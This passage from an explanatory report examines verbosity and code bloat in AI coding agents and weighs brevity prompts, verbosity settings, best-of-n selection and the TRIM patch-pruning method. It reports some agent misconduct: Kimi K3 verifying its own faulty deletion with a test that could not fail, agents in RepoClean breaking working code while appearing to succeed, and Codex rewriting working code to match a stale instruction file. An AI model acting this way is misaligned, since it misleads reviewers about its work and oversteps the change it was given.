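Equal rewards explain why training might fail to correct the habit of keeping old code, but not how the habit started. One possible advantage of keeping the code is safety, since deleting a line can break a passing test, while adding a narrow condition leaves most of the program's behavior unchanged. The leaderboard patches don't support this very well, because 85% of those that removed or replaced the old logic passed, compared with 72% of those that put a condition around it. The comparison isn't fair, though, since models may use conditions more often on harder tasks.

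Tests also can't be the immediate cause of the failures in CanItDelete, where the model has no tests to satisfy and the request asks for removal. They could still matter indirectly, if models had little practice at deleting code during training. Ebrahimi and colleagues favor this explanation. Their small pilot, which added deletion examples to a model's training, gives it some support and is covered with the other training methods.

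### Not knowing where to stop

A programmer deleting a feature has to decide which code belongs to it. Removing an export option might also mean removing its helper functions, its settings and the code that calls it, but not a date formatter that other code also uses. Adding a condition that skips the old code avoids this decision, because the programmer only needs to know when to skip it.

The best evidence that models have trouble deciding where a deletion starts and ends is the last column of the CanItDelete results. Giving models the exact lines settled this for them, and it was the only help that worked for every model. But a list of lines also prevents a model from overlooking one of the places to change, and a typical task has four. Naming the regions should have prevented some of those oversights too, yet it helped much less. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that models have trouble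 with the boundaries. Nobody measured how confident the models were about their deletions.

Developers remove logging statements, which record what a program is doing, when they become noisy or expose private data. In *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned 387 real removals into tasks for four coding agents. Nearly all the results were valid code, but only 11–20% removed the same logging code as the developer and left unrelated code alone. The agents missed some statements and removed others that the developer had kept.

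An exact match is a strict standard, since two developers might well disagree about which messages are worth recording. Still, the most useful extra information was the commit message and the developers' discussion, which give the reason for the removal. In one case, the AI project vLLM had a setting meant to turn off request logging, but two statements logged requests regardless. Anyone who has read the complaint about this can see which two statements have to go and why the other logs should stay, which is much harder to tell from the code alone.

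In large projects, the boundary can run through many files. The average cleanup task in *RepoClean* requires deleting 257 lines across about 16 files. The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, restored all the tests in only 23% of tasks. It still deleted 76% of the obsolete lines in an average task, and across all the models, only 2% of unsuccessful attempts contained no deletions.

The researchers also told three models which files contained obsolete code. GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate rose from 15% to 27.5%, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell slightly, even though it deleted more of the right lines. A model that is told the file must still work out which parts of it the current program uses. In one task, DeepSeek kept an old method it should have deleted and wrote a new method to support it. In another, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the program still needed. It then tested its work by checking that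 the method was gone, so the test passed despite the mistake.

Uncertainty about boundaries best explains failures when someone has asked for a deletion. It probably matters less in an ordinary bug fix like the shop example, where only one line needs deleting. The more likely reasons there are that the request never mentions removal and the tests pass without it. A team can address both by naming the obsolete code in the request and checking afterwards that it is gone.

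### When keeping the code is reasonable

Like the bloat ratio, deletion recall compares a patch with the developer's, though there is often more than one good repair. Suppose a function crashes on an empty list. The developer replaces its loop with a built-in function that handles empty lists, and another programmer adds a line that returns zero when the list is empty. The second patch has a deletion recall of zero because it keeps the loop, but many reviewers would prefer it. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the developer patch as a reference, not as the only correct answer.

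The objection applies especially to the most common kind of Guard-and-Go patch, where the old code still runs for every input except the reported one. Keeping that code may be safer if other programs depend on its behavior, as they often do with a public library. The next reader still has to understand two paths instead of one. But the old path is waste only if nobody needs it, and the researchers' labels don't show whether anybody does.

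Caution about unfamiliar code can also be sound. Parnas's warning about changes by people who don't know the original design applies to deletions as much as to additions. In RepoClean, all seven models broke something that had been working, in 115 of 1,400 attempts overall. In 72 of those, the agent had also repaired at least one of the failing test files, so a reviewer who glanced only at the repaired part could have thought the cleanup had gone well.

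This defense doesn't cover every line an agent keeps. In the shop example, the agent can tell from the code that the second multiplication never has a valid use. It can't always tell, for instance when customers' own programs might call an old function. It then has a good reason to keep the function and tell the user why. If it just adds a condition that keeps the function, without explanation, the reviewer has no sign that there was a decision to make.

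## Asking for shorter answers

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, but they can ask it for shorter answers. They can make a general request for brevity, set a word limit, list what to leave out, show an example of the right length, or use a verbosity setting if the provider offers one. Any of these can shorten an answer, but a careless request can also make the model leave out a caveat or correction the reader needed.

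### A general request for brevity

An instruction such as "be concise" doesn't specify what to cut, but it often works on current models. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 writes longer replies by default than earlier Opus models, but a short request for conciseness is effective. If the system prompt is long, the guide recommends adding a reminder near the end. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says a short instruction works as well as naming each wordy habit.

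Neither guide gives figures, but Poddar and colleagues tested several simple prompts that asked for shorter answers or restricted their content. The best of these shortened responses enough to cut energy use by 25–60% while maintaining quality. Their questions were mostly factual, so the result is weaker evidence about requests that need detailed answers.

"Be concise" can sometimes make responses too short when a model is already brief. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* gives this warning about GPT-5.6, which it describes as more concise by default than GPT-5.5. By contrast, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra tends toward detailed, formatted responses. A team that changes models therefore has to retest its old brevity instructions and may need to delete them.

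### A word limit

A word limit gives the model a target length but doesn't specify what to cut. It suits text that has to fit a fixed space, such as a notification, but works less well for a general assistant, because 100 words is far too many to give the year the Suez Canal opened and too few to compare mortgages.

Models follow such limits only roughly. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, asked four larger open models to answer test problems briefly. The prompts allowed fewer than 50 words for math, at most 10 for reading questions, and a letter plus one sentence for multiple choice. The median response fell from 197 tokens to 78, or about 60 words by the study's conversion. That is still longer than even the math limit, so many responses probably exceeded their limits. Three small models shortened their responses by only 15%. All seven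 models are old, but a team can easily check its own model by counting the words in its answers.

A token cap is stricter, but Anthropic explains that on Claude models it covers hidden reasoning and visible text together, so a tight cap can cut off the answer. An OpenAI help page suggests instead setting a limit in the prompt and telling the model to say "Need more room" if the answer won't fit.

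#### The Claude Code length limits

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how a word limit made the company's coding agent worse in April 2026. Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4.7, which was wordier than its predecessor. The extra text made the model better at hard problems but used more tokens, so the company tried to shorten the output through training, product changes, and the system prompt.

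One addition to Claude Code's system prompt told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". A tool call is an action the agent takes, such as reading a file or running a test.

Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks, saw no loss on the evaluations it ran, and released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on April 16. While investigating complaints that Claude Code had become worse, it removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the instruction for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

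The complaints are poor evidence about the word limits because they had begun by early March. Two other changes explain many of them. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4 and reversed this on April 7. From March 26 to April 10, a bug repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The line-by-line test is better evidence, but the drop appeared on only one evaluation, and Anthropic says the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes.

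Anthropic doesn't explain why the limits hurt. An agent may use the text between tool calls to note what it has found and what it will try next, so a 25-word cap could interfere with its work. The exception for tasks that need more detail applied only to the final response. But Anthropic gives no separate results for the two limits, so either could have caused the damage.

Anthropic's later advice on progress updates specifies when the model should write rather than how many words it should use. For Opus 5, Anthropic suggests asking for one sentence before the first tool call, then a brief update only when the model finds something important or changes direction. Fable 5.1, by contrast, tends to write too few updates, so Anthropic tells developers to remove any instruction that limits them.

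AI companies have also begun to question long system prompts. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models. OpenAI reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its coding-agent tests and cut total tokens by 41–66%. Part of that reduction may come from the shorter prompts themselves.

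### A list of what to leave out

Listing what to omit gives the prompt writer more control over what the model cuts. In the Suez Canal answer, telling the model to omit restatements of the question and closing offers of help would remove some of the excess and keep the date.

Such a list can remove only plain filler, which made up about a quarter of the text that Poddar and colleagues labeled and probably makes up less of what current models write. Cutting further means removing explanation and background, which some readers want.

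For that reason, the list should also include what has to stay. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 guide has a sample instruction to keep all required facts, decisions, caveats and next steps, and to trim introductions, repetition, generic reassurance and optional background first. With that order, a model that cuts too much should at least remove the background before any caveats.

Lists of what to leave out can be too narrow or too broad. One sample prompt in OpenAI's GPT-6 guide bans stock phrases such as "delve" and "Bottom Line:", which may improve the style but will hardly shorten the answer. Another, meant to stop the model from pausing for approval, forbids unsolicited warnings and disclaimers about hypothetical risks. If a developer copied that line into a medical assistant's prompt, the assistant might omit a warning about a drug interaction because the patient didn't ask for one.

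Anthropic recommends telling the model what to do instead of what to avoid, for example by asking for flowing paragraphs rather than forbidding markdown. It also warns that a long block of rules against lists and bold type can make Fable 5.1 leave out structure that the content needs, because that model already formats less than earlier ones.

### An example of the right length

An example shows the model length, tone and structure at once, which helps when the right length is hard to describe. Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer these features, and its Opus 5 guide says that positive examples of a communication style tend to work better than prohibitions. Neither claim comes with published measurements.

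The model may copy the examples too closely. If every example is a single sentence without a caveat, the model may leave caveats out of answers that need them. OpenAI recommends examples of consistent length, while Anthropic recommends varied examples that cover unusual cases. Consistent examples make sense for product descriptions that must all fit the same space. For an assistant that receives all kinds of questions, the examples should include a question that needs a longer answer and one in which the user has a fact wrong.

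### A verbosity setting

Some OpenAI models have a `text.verbosity` setting, which developers can set to low, medium (the default) or high for each request. OpenAI says the setting influences how much detail the model gives but imposes no hard limit. In its GPT-5.5 guide, the company says low is often a better starting point for concise responses. For GPT-5.6, it recommends using the setting to control the general level of detail and the prompt to specify what a particular task requires.

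The verbosity setting may be little more than another instruction. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, contains evidence that the setting reaches the model as a line in its prompt. The line gives the desired verbosity on a scale from 1 to 10, with low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 5. One user in the thread complained that low had no effect on GPT-5.1 when reasoning was off. These are users' observations of an old model. OpenAI's guide for GPT-6 uses sample prompts to control style and doesn't mention the setting, so developers should check that their model supports it.

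Anthropic's effort setting looks similar but controls how much the model thinks. Anthropic says lowering it on Opus 5 doesn't reliably shorten the visible reply. Lowering effort may help more on Fable 5, which Anthropic says is more likely to elaborate at higher effort.

### Does brevity make answers less accurate?

Two studies seem to conflict. Hakim found that asking for brevity made larger models much more accurate. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, found that such requests made many models more likely to repeat false claims.

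| | Hakim | Le Jeune and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 115 test problems on which small models had beaten large ones | 876 questions based on satirical or misleading material |
| Request for brevity | A word limit, or a letter and one sentence | "briefly", "in a few words" or similar |
| What counted as correct | The answer in the key | Any reply that didn't present the false story as fact |
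| Result | Larger models rose from 40.2% to 66.5% | 11 of 17 models did significantly worse, by up to 20% |

#### Why the gain is probably overstated

Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 problems, then tested brevity only on the 115 where small models did better than large ones. Some of the large models' failures on those problems must have happened only because of the original wording, and almost any new wording would have fixed a few of them. To separate this from the effect of brevity, the study would have needed another reworded prompt that didn't ask for a short answer.

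The effect on ordinary problems is also unknown, because Hakim didn't test the brief prompts on them. The 115 problems are 7.7% of the total, so a gain of 26.3 points on them would raise overall accuracy by about 2 points. A loss of 2.2 points on the rest would cancel that gain.

The brief prompts changed the format of the answer as well as its length. On multiple-choice questions, the ordinary prompt gave the question followed by "Answer:", while the brief prompt asked for the letter. The grading software searched each response for a letter and marked it wrong if it found no clear one, so some of the improvement may come from answers being easier to grade. Hakim checked the grading on 200 random responses and found it 98.5% accurate, but grading errors would be more common among problems chosen because large models scored badly on them.

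The reading questions fit this suspicion. Their ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", and the gap between small and larger models did not shrink with the brief prompt (23.5 points before, 24.3 after). Hakim attributes this to brevity cutting short the elaboration these questions need, but the brief prompt allowed more text than the ordinary one because it also asked for a reason.

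The math problems are better evidence for the study's main claim, that long answers give a model more chances to go wrong. Neither math prompt prescribed a format for the final answer, and the larger models went from 13.1 points behind the small ones to 7.7 points ahead. But there were only 13 of these problems. Across all the problems, the larger models scored 61.7% when asked for the answer alone and 66.5% with a short explanation, so some of the reasoning was useful.

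*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* also distinguishes padding from reasoning. It compared three families of small models that answer questions about images. The generally wordy models were no more accurate than the concise ones. Models that wrote out their reasoning step by step were more accurate, but the gain was smaller at the larger of the two sizes tested. The families were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

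#### Why short answers repeat false claims

*Phare* tests models with trick questions. One is which country plans to send elite units to secure French institutions if a certain party wins the elections. The story is satire, so the model should answer that it has no information about such a plan rather than name a country.

Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that brevity leaves too little room for the explanation needed to reject a false claim. That can't be the full explanation, because "I know of no such plan" is shorter than many wrong answers, and the judges would have accepted it. A request to answer "in a few words" may also imply that a short factual answer exists, and so push the model toward giving one.

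Six of the 17 models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini, showed no significant difference. Three LLM judges decided each case by majority vote, and they may have judged very short replies less reliably. All 17 models are now old, but a later round of the benchmark, *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, found that newer models aren't always better at avoiding false statements.

The two studies don't really conflict. Each of Hakim's problems had a correct answer that was a single letter, word or number, so the rest of the reply was optional. In *Phare*, the correct reply had to challenge the question. A team can therefore ask for brevity fairly safely where questions are well formed, but should explicitly tell the model to keep corrections where users may be mistaken. Many leading models now reason before they reply, so a short reply doesn't have to mean less reasoning, but neither experiment shows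 how much this changes the results.

### A worked prompt

Suppose the online shop from earlier has a support assistant that writes too much. Someone adds the obvious instructions:

```text
You are a support assistant for an online shop.
Be concise. Answer in 30 words or fewer.
Do not add disclaimers.
```

This will shorten the replies, but the shop doesn't accept returns of sale items, and the model might treat that condition as a disclaimer. If a customer asks how to use the member discount on a gift card, which the shop doesn't allow, the prompt also encourages a quick set of instructions that won't work. A safer version might be:

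```text
You are a support assistant for an online shop.

You can ask a customer service model to answer the question in its first sentence and then include only what could change what the customer does next, such as a condition, a deadline, a cost or a next step.

If the question assumes something untrue, correct it first.
If you said something earlier that was wrong and could affect the
customer's decision, correct that too.

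Leave out restatements of the question, general reassurance and
closing offers of help.

Most answers need one to three sentences. Use more when the customer
asks for an explanation or needs several steps.

For example, if a customer asks whether a lamp that arrived three weeks
ago can go back, write: "Yes, if it's unused and wasn't on sale. You
have 30 days from delivery."
```

The new prompt is much longer than the old one, but the customer sees only the replies. The rule about earlier mistakes follows a sample instruction in Anthropic's Opus 5 guide that limits corrections to errors that would change the user's code, conclusions or decisions. The length guidance is a range with an exception, so the model doesn't have to drop a condition to meet a length limit.

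#### Checking that caveats and corrections survive

Before measuring length, the team should write down what each answer must contain. For the shop, the test cases might include these:

| Situation | What the reply must contain |
|---|---|
| A customer asks when an order shipped | The date |
| A customer asks about returning a lamp | The 30-day limit and the exception for sale items |
| A customer asks how to use the member discount on a gift card | A statement that the discount doesn't apply |
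| The assistant gave the wrong return deadline earlier in the conversation | The right deadline, and an admission that the earlier one was wrong |

About twenty cases of each kind are enough to reveal a serious problem. The team runs each case with the original prompt, which doesn't ask for brevity, and with the new one, repeating it a few times with each because a model's replies vary. A person who knows the shop's rules then marks which required points are missing. If replies to the new prompt omit points that replies to the original included, the team removes the new prompt's brevity instructions one at a time to find the cause.

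A check of this size can't detect a loss as small as the one in Claude Code. On 100 coding tasks, a drop of three percentage points is three more failures, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's first evaluations missed the problem. The company now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might reduce quality. A smaller team can give the new prompt to a fraction of its users first and watch for follow-up questions that the longer answers used to prevent.

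## Instructing coding agents to keep changes small

Cutting an agent's code can take longer than writing it. In *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a programmer who uses OpenAI's Codex describes a session in which the agent wrote a few hundred lines in half an hour and then took four hours to shorten and simplify them. The programmer adds that better written guidance for the agent is helping. Preventing the excess would take less work than removing it, but the evidence that instructions can prevent it is mixed.

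### What to tell the agent, and where

Instructions against over-engineering tend to make the same few requests:

```text
Change only what the task needs.
Before writing new code, search for existing code that does the job.
Add no options, fallbacks or checks for cases that cannot happen.
Delete code that your change leaves unused.
Add a test for each bug you fix.
Report other problems you notice instead of fixing them.
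```

The line about checks is meant to prevent patches like one described in *When Models Edit Too Much*. The correct repair changed one line, but GPT-5.4 added 60 lines that validated inputs, converted data types and handled missing values, none of which the tests required.

Asking an agent to reuse code works only if it can find that code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, mentions an experiment in which GPT-3.5 couldn't look up a project's own functions. It reused none of them and wrote redundant ones. Current agents can search a repository, so the instruction should ask them to search for existing code.

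The line about tests is there because an agent could otherwise obey "keep the patch small" by leaving them out. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer on SWE-bench Verified, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files. Many teams would want to keep the tests that agents added, because they caught 68% of the bugs the researchers planted.

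A developer can put these rules in the request, a project instruction file or the system prompt. The request covers one task, the project file (often called AGENTS.md) covers every task in its repository, and the system prompt applies wherever people use the agent. General rules fit best in the project file, but the developer should name obsolete code in the request, because the agent may have no other way to identify it.

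Someone has to keep the project file current, because agents may follow it even when it contradicts the code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Codex and Claude Code on 40 projects with outdated files. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. When the researchers restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Claude Code never rewrote existing code, but only 7.5% of its choices matched the code already there.

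Adding one sentence raised that share to 94.4% for Claude Code. With the same sentence, Codex went from following the code in fewer than 1% of its choices to 88.3%, and it stopped rewriting existing code. A project could try a line such as "If this file and the code disagree, follow the code and tell me."

### Cleaner code that still gets worse

Orlanski and colleagues tested two sets of quality instructions on SlopCodeBench, where an agent repeatedly extends its own program. The baseline prompt asked only for a program that met the specification.

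The "anti-slop" prompt instructed the agent to avoid "god functions", which try to do everything, and to minimize bad habits such as abnormal defensive checks, variables used only once, comments a human wouldn't add, trivial wrappers and heavy nesting. At later checkpoints, it also instructed the agent to focus only on the new features.

The "plan-first" prompt contained instructions to plan, write a simple solution, cover every edge case and then refactor. It also included the same list of bad habits, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of planning from the effect of the list.

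| Model and prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints with all tests passing | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex, baseline | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex, anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex, plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4, baseline | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| GPT 5.4, anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
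| GPT 5.4, plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | $0.83 |
| GPT 5.5, baseline | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| GPT 5.5, anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |
| GPT 5.5, plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | $1.61 |

Both prompts lowered erosion (the share of complexity in the most complex functions) and verbosity (the share of duplicated or wasteful lines) for every model. The anti-slop prompt had the larger effect, cutting GPT 5.5's erosion by more than half. Some of this improvement is unsurprising because the prompts mention faults that the scores count, such as single-use variables. Neither score shows whether the programs became shorter or had fewer unnecessary features.

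The code started cleaner but mostly kept getting worse, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that improved from the first checkpoint to the last. The instructions therefore give a project a cleaner start, but the code still needs regular cleanup if agents keep extending it.

The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average, and fewer programs passed all their tests. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.5 passed all the tests at 18 of the 196 checkpoints, down from 29. GPT 5.4 fell from 21 to 18, and GPT 5.3 Codex stayed at 22.

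These losses are uncertain because Orlanski and colleagues list only one run for each combination. The score also exaggerates early mistakes, since each checkpoint repeats the tests from earlier ones. On the tests of core features alone, GPT 5.5 fell only from 66.8% to 63.3%. The losses may have occurred because the agent left out checks the hidden tests required, but the experiment didn't examine this. A team that adopts such a prompt should test error handling as well as the main features.

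### Instructions and examples when code grows

Users can show an agent an example of compact code instead of describing it. Bohr (2025) compared the two approaches in *Show and Tell*, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model. The model first wrote a small Python tool that checked data files and calculated statistics. It then received its own code back with a request to improve the readability, maintainability and error handling.

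Bohr tested four system prompts, with 40 runs each: an empty prompt, one with instructions, one with two short functions as examples, and one with both the instructions and the examples. The instructions ruled out defensive code unless the task required it, limited documentation to functions whose purpose was unclear, and ended with "Write the minimum code that works."

| System prompt | First version | Added in the revision | Growth |
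|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2,560 tokens | 266 tokens | 10% |
| Examples | 2,036 tokens | 268 tokens | 13% |
| Instructions | 1,113 tokens | 175 tokens | 16% |
| Instructions and examples | 759 tokens | 126 tokens | 17% |

Bohr concludes that instructions keep limiting code as it grows, while examples affect only the first version. This is true when growth is measured in tokens added, but the programs written with instructions grew the most in percentage terms. Which measure is better depends on whether a longer program needs proportionally more improvement, which the experiment can't show. The model also wasn't asked to add a feature, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the prompts affect code that has to grow to support new features.

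The difference in total length is much clearer. After the revision, programs written with both instructions and examples were less than a third as long as those written with an empty prompt. Part of the reduction came from documentation, since nearly every function and class had a description with the empty prompt, but only 38% did with instructions.

Nearly all the programs passed the test, but it was easy. A program only had to process a five-row file and produce a results file or print statistics, so one that crashed on a damaged file could still pass.

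### Asking for quality, or choosing the best of several attempts

Kadam also re-tested ten ways of improving generated code on Claude Opus 5.5 and three open models. One was to add an instruction that named the desired quality, such as maintainability. Asking for maintainable code is different from asking for less code.

When models had a single attempt, this instruction made the results slightly worse by one measure. An automatic code analyzer found 21 to 29 maintainability issues per 1,000 lines without the instruction, depending on the model. Adding it raised that count by 4 to 7 for every model and made the solutions 9–14% longer. Code complexity and an LLM judge's scores barely changed, so the code may not have been harder to work with, but there was little sign that it was better.

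#### How best-of-n selection works

In best-of-n selection, the model writes n independent solutions to the same task. The software discards any that fail the available tests, scores the rest and keeps the one with the best score.

Suppose a team asks an agent four times to fix the double discount in the online shop. One patch fails the tests. Of the three that pass, one adds a condition around the faulty line, one rewrites the function in 20 lines, and one deletes the faulty line. If the team chooses the passing patch that adds the fewest lines, it will choose the deletion.

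Whether selection helps depends on the ranking rule. Kadam ranked solutions by code analyzer warnings, which might not separate the deletion from the useless condition. Ranking by total patch size would count against a patch that rightly deletes a large module. Selection also can't help if all four attempts keep the faulty line.

Kadam compared best-of-n with other techniques that used the same number of model calls. With four calls on Claude Opus 5.5, plain best-of-n left 15.3 issues per 1,000 lines. Adding the quality instruction to all four attempts and selecting in the same way left 20.0 issues.

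Selecting outputs by analyzer warnings gave best-of-n an advantage on that measure, so Kadam also compared the techniques on complexity, an LLM judge's scores and two security benchmarks. Best-of-n matched or beat each of the other techniques (quality instructions, planning, self-critique, a separate reviewer and retrieved examples) in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. Much of the benefit of elaborate prompting therefore seems to come from giving the model more attempts.

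Four attempts cost roughly four times as much as one, and selecting among them can make code less correct. With two of the open models, the selected solutions passed fewer hidden tests as the number of attempts grew. Selection can use only the available tests, so each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong solution to pass them and look clean.

#### Why the two studies differ

Orlanski and colleagues found that quality instructions made code cleaner, while Kadam found that code written in a single attempt with such instructions had more issues. The wording of the instructions probably explains part of the difference. Orlanski and colleagues' anti-slop prompt listed specific faults, several of which the benchmark counts. Kadam's instruction named only a general quality, and a separate analyzer checked the code for faults.

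Kadam's baseline was also stronger because every prompt in the maintainability tests already included the benchmark's own request about style or structure, so the quality instruction was a second request. CanItDelete similarly found that telling models more firmly to delete code hardly helped when the request already named the code.

The tasks also differed. Kadam measured maintainability on short programs and edits, while SlopCodeBench programs grow over several stages, so duplicated code and oversized functions have time to accumulate.

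To measure correctness, Kadam also ran agents on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long tasks in real repositories. Quality instructions caused no clear drop in success rate. Planning first lowered Claude Opus 5.5's success rate from 75.2% to 68.2%, even with the best of four runs selected. Results on other models were mixed, so teams shouldn't assume that adding a planning step is harmless.

Bohr's experiment suggests that the wording of a request affects how much code a model writes. Asking for the minimum code cut the first version by more than half, but the later request for readability, maintainability and error handling made the code longer under every system prompt. Nobody has compared the two requests on the same task. Until someone does, developers who want less code should ask for it and name the parts to leave out.

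*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* cites earlier research in which asking for minimal changes barely helped in large codebases. Asking models to preserve existing code did reduce unnecessary edits to single functions, perhaps because they could see all the code they were supposed to preserve.

### Long lists of prohibitions

With its newest models, Anthropic's Claude Code team now tries to avoid writing a new rule each time an agent adds something annoying. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), team member Thariq Shihipar said the team had moved to more context and "fewer 'do not do this'" instructions. Claude responds very strongly to prohibitions, which causes trouble when one conflicts with what a user asks for later.

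Wu recommended looking for cases where a rule would be wrong. The team had told Claude Code always to verify changes to a user interface, which made little sense when someone wanted a quick text change. A rule against bloat can have the same problem. "Never add helper functions" prevents some needless ones, but it also makes an agent copy code that two parts of a program should share. "Add a helper only when two places need it now" avoids both problems.

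Wu and Shihipar gave no separate results for removing prohibitions. Anthropic shortened the prompt for its most advanced models but kept the full version for older ones, so a team that uses several models may need different instructions for each. Short rules can also do harm, as Claude Code's word limit did.

The team also removed examples from the prompt, because the newer models came up with better ideas without them. Bohr got the shortest code by combining examples with instructions, but on a much older model. Anthropic's general prompting guide still recommends examples, so developers should test their own tasks with and without them.

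A result in Kadam's review is another reason to keep the list short. On a benchmark called RACE, almost no model's code was both correct and compliant when the prompt made five style and structure requests at once. The test is strict, because breaking any one request counts as a failure.

### A worked instruction for one change

Suppose the online shop used to charge for delivery by weight. It introduced a flat rate behind a setting, and that setting has been on for every customer for a year. A developer wants an agent to remove the old calculation:

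```text
Every order already pays the flat delivery rate. Remove the old
weight-based calculation. Customers should see no difference.

Files to change: delivery.py, checkout.py, settings.py and their tests.

Delete:
- weight_based_cost() and its price table
- the FLAT_RATE setting, every check of it, and the code that runs
  when it is off
- tests that cover only the old calculation
- imports and helpers that nothing uses after these deletions

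Keep:
- parcel_weight(), because returns.py uses it to print labels
- the delivery charges saved with past orders
- the name and result of delivery_cost(order), because partner
  shops call it

Use the existing flat_rate() function. This change needs no new
functions or settings.

A prompt for removing old code can tell the agent to stop and ask before deleting anything that code outside the specified files still uses. It can also tell the agent that if all the old code is already gone, it should say so and change nothing.

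You are done when the remaining tests pass and a search finds none of
the deleted names. List any other cleanup you would suggest, but leave
it for a separate change.
```

The instruction names the code to delete because a general request for cleanup would leave the agent to work out where the old feature ends. If the developer already knows the exact lines, they are worth including, because they helped the models in CanItDelete much more than names did.

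The final check needs both the search and the tests. The search finds old code the agent missed, and the tests can show that the agent deleted too much, as Kimi K3 did in RepoClean.

The list of things to keep includes reasons that the code alone might not show. An agent that knows partner shops call `delivery_cost(order)` can infer that adding a required argument would break those calls, even though the instruction covers only the function's name and result.

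Allowing an agent to change nothing can also backfire. The agent that Gloaguen and colleagues tested left more half-fixed bugs unfinished when it had that option. The instruction therefore includes the word "all", in case someone has already removed part of the old code, but nobody has tested whether the word helps.

An agent that runs overnight has nobody to ask, so the developer can tell it to leave any doubtful code in place, finish the rest, and list what it left and why.

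An instruction this long makes sense for a removal that affects several files. For the double discount, two sentences would be enough: "Delete the line in `checkout` that takes the discount off a second time. Add a test for the total."

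## Removing unnecessary code before it is merged

Even a well-instructed agent can submit code that the change doesn't need. This code is easiest to remove before the team merges the patch into the project's main version. A program can remove some of it by undoing pieces of the patch and re-running the tests. Reviewers have to catch the rest, and they seem to delete very little.

### Leftover edits

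An agent often needs several attempts to fix a bug. If it doesn't undo the failed ones, those changes stay in the patch. Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026), in *TRIM*, call such changes CodeSlop and define the amount as

```
leftover edits = len(patch) − len(smallest patch that still works)
```

Length is the number of added and deleted lines. The smallest patch is the shortest one you can get by removing parts of the agent's patch, so a completely different, shorter fix doesn't count.

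Their main example is a memory leak in the Linux kernel. An agent called SWE-agent fixed it in three rounds of editing and testing. The final patch changed 21 lines in five places, but only three of those lines were needed, and they matched the human fix. TRIM, the researchers' pruning program, finds them as follows:

1. It replays the record of the agent's work, keeps the edits that survive in the final patch, and groups them by the test runs between them. The Linux patch has three groups, containing one, one and three edits.
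2. It undoes a whole group and re-runs the test. If the bug stays fixed and the patch is shorter, the group stays out. Here the two groups from the failed rounds go. The last group has to stay, because without it the leak returns.
3. It regroups the remaining edits by file and tries undoing each file's edits. The Linux patch changes only one file, so this step removes nothing.
4. It undoes the remaining edits one at a time. Two of the three go, which leaves the three necessary lines.

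TRIM repeats each stage until it can remove nothing more, but the resulting patch may still not be the smallest possible. For example, if one edit renames a function and another updates its only caller, undoing either edit alone breaks the program, although undoing both would be harmless. Removing whole groups of edits first catches such a pair if the agent made both edits between the same two test runs.

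#### Comparison with delta debugging

Delta debugging is an older technique that needs only the final patch. It undoes different combinations of the changed blocks and tests each result, without knowing which blocks the agent wrote together. On repairs by the agent CrashFixer, it removed 31.5% of the changed lines and TRIM removed 32.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But delta debugging needed about 5,200 test runs, while TRIM needed about 2,600. Since each kernel test takes around 30 minutes, TRIM saved about 1,300 hours of machine time. A project with fast tests may do just as well with delta debugging, which also works without the agent's record.

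#### How much TRIM removes

Across four agents, TRIM shortened kernel patches by 17.9–32.9%. These figures leave out bugs that an agent fixed with a single edit, where there was nothing to prune.

On SWE-bench Verified, TRIM removed 20% of the changed lines in existing files. All of that reduction came from 90 of the 327 patches, and the other 237 didn't change. When new files are included, the reduction was 63.5%, and about half of the removed lines came from scratch scripts that the agent had written to reproduce the bug. A team could catch many of these scripts by listing the new files in each patch.

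TRIM can miss unnecessary code within a single edit. If the agent in the shop example fixed the faulty line and added the useless condition in the same edit, TRIM can only undo the whole edit. That would bring the bug back, so the condition stays.

#### Are failed attempts the main cause?
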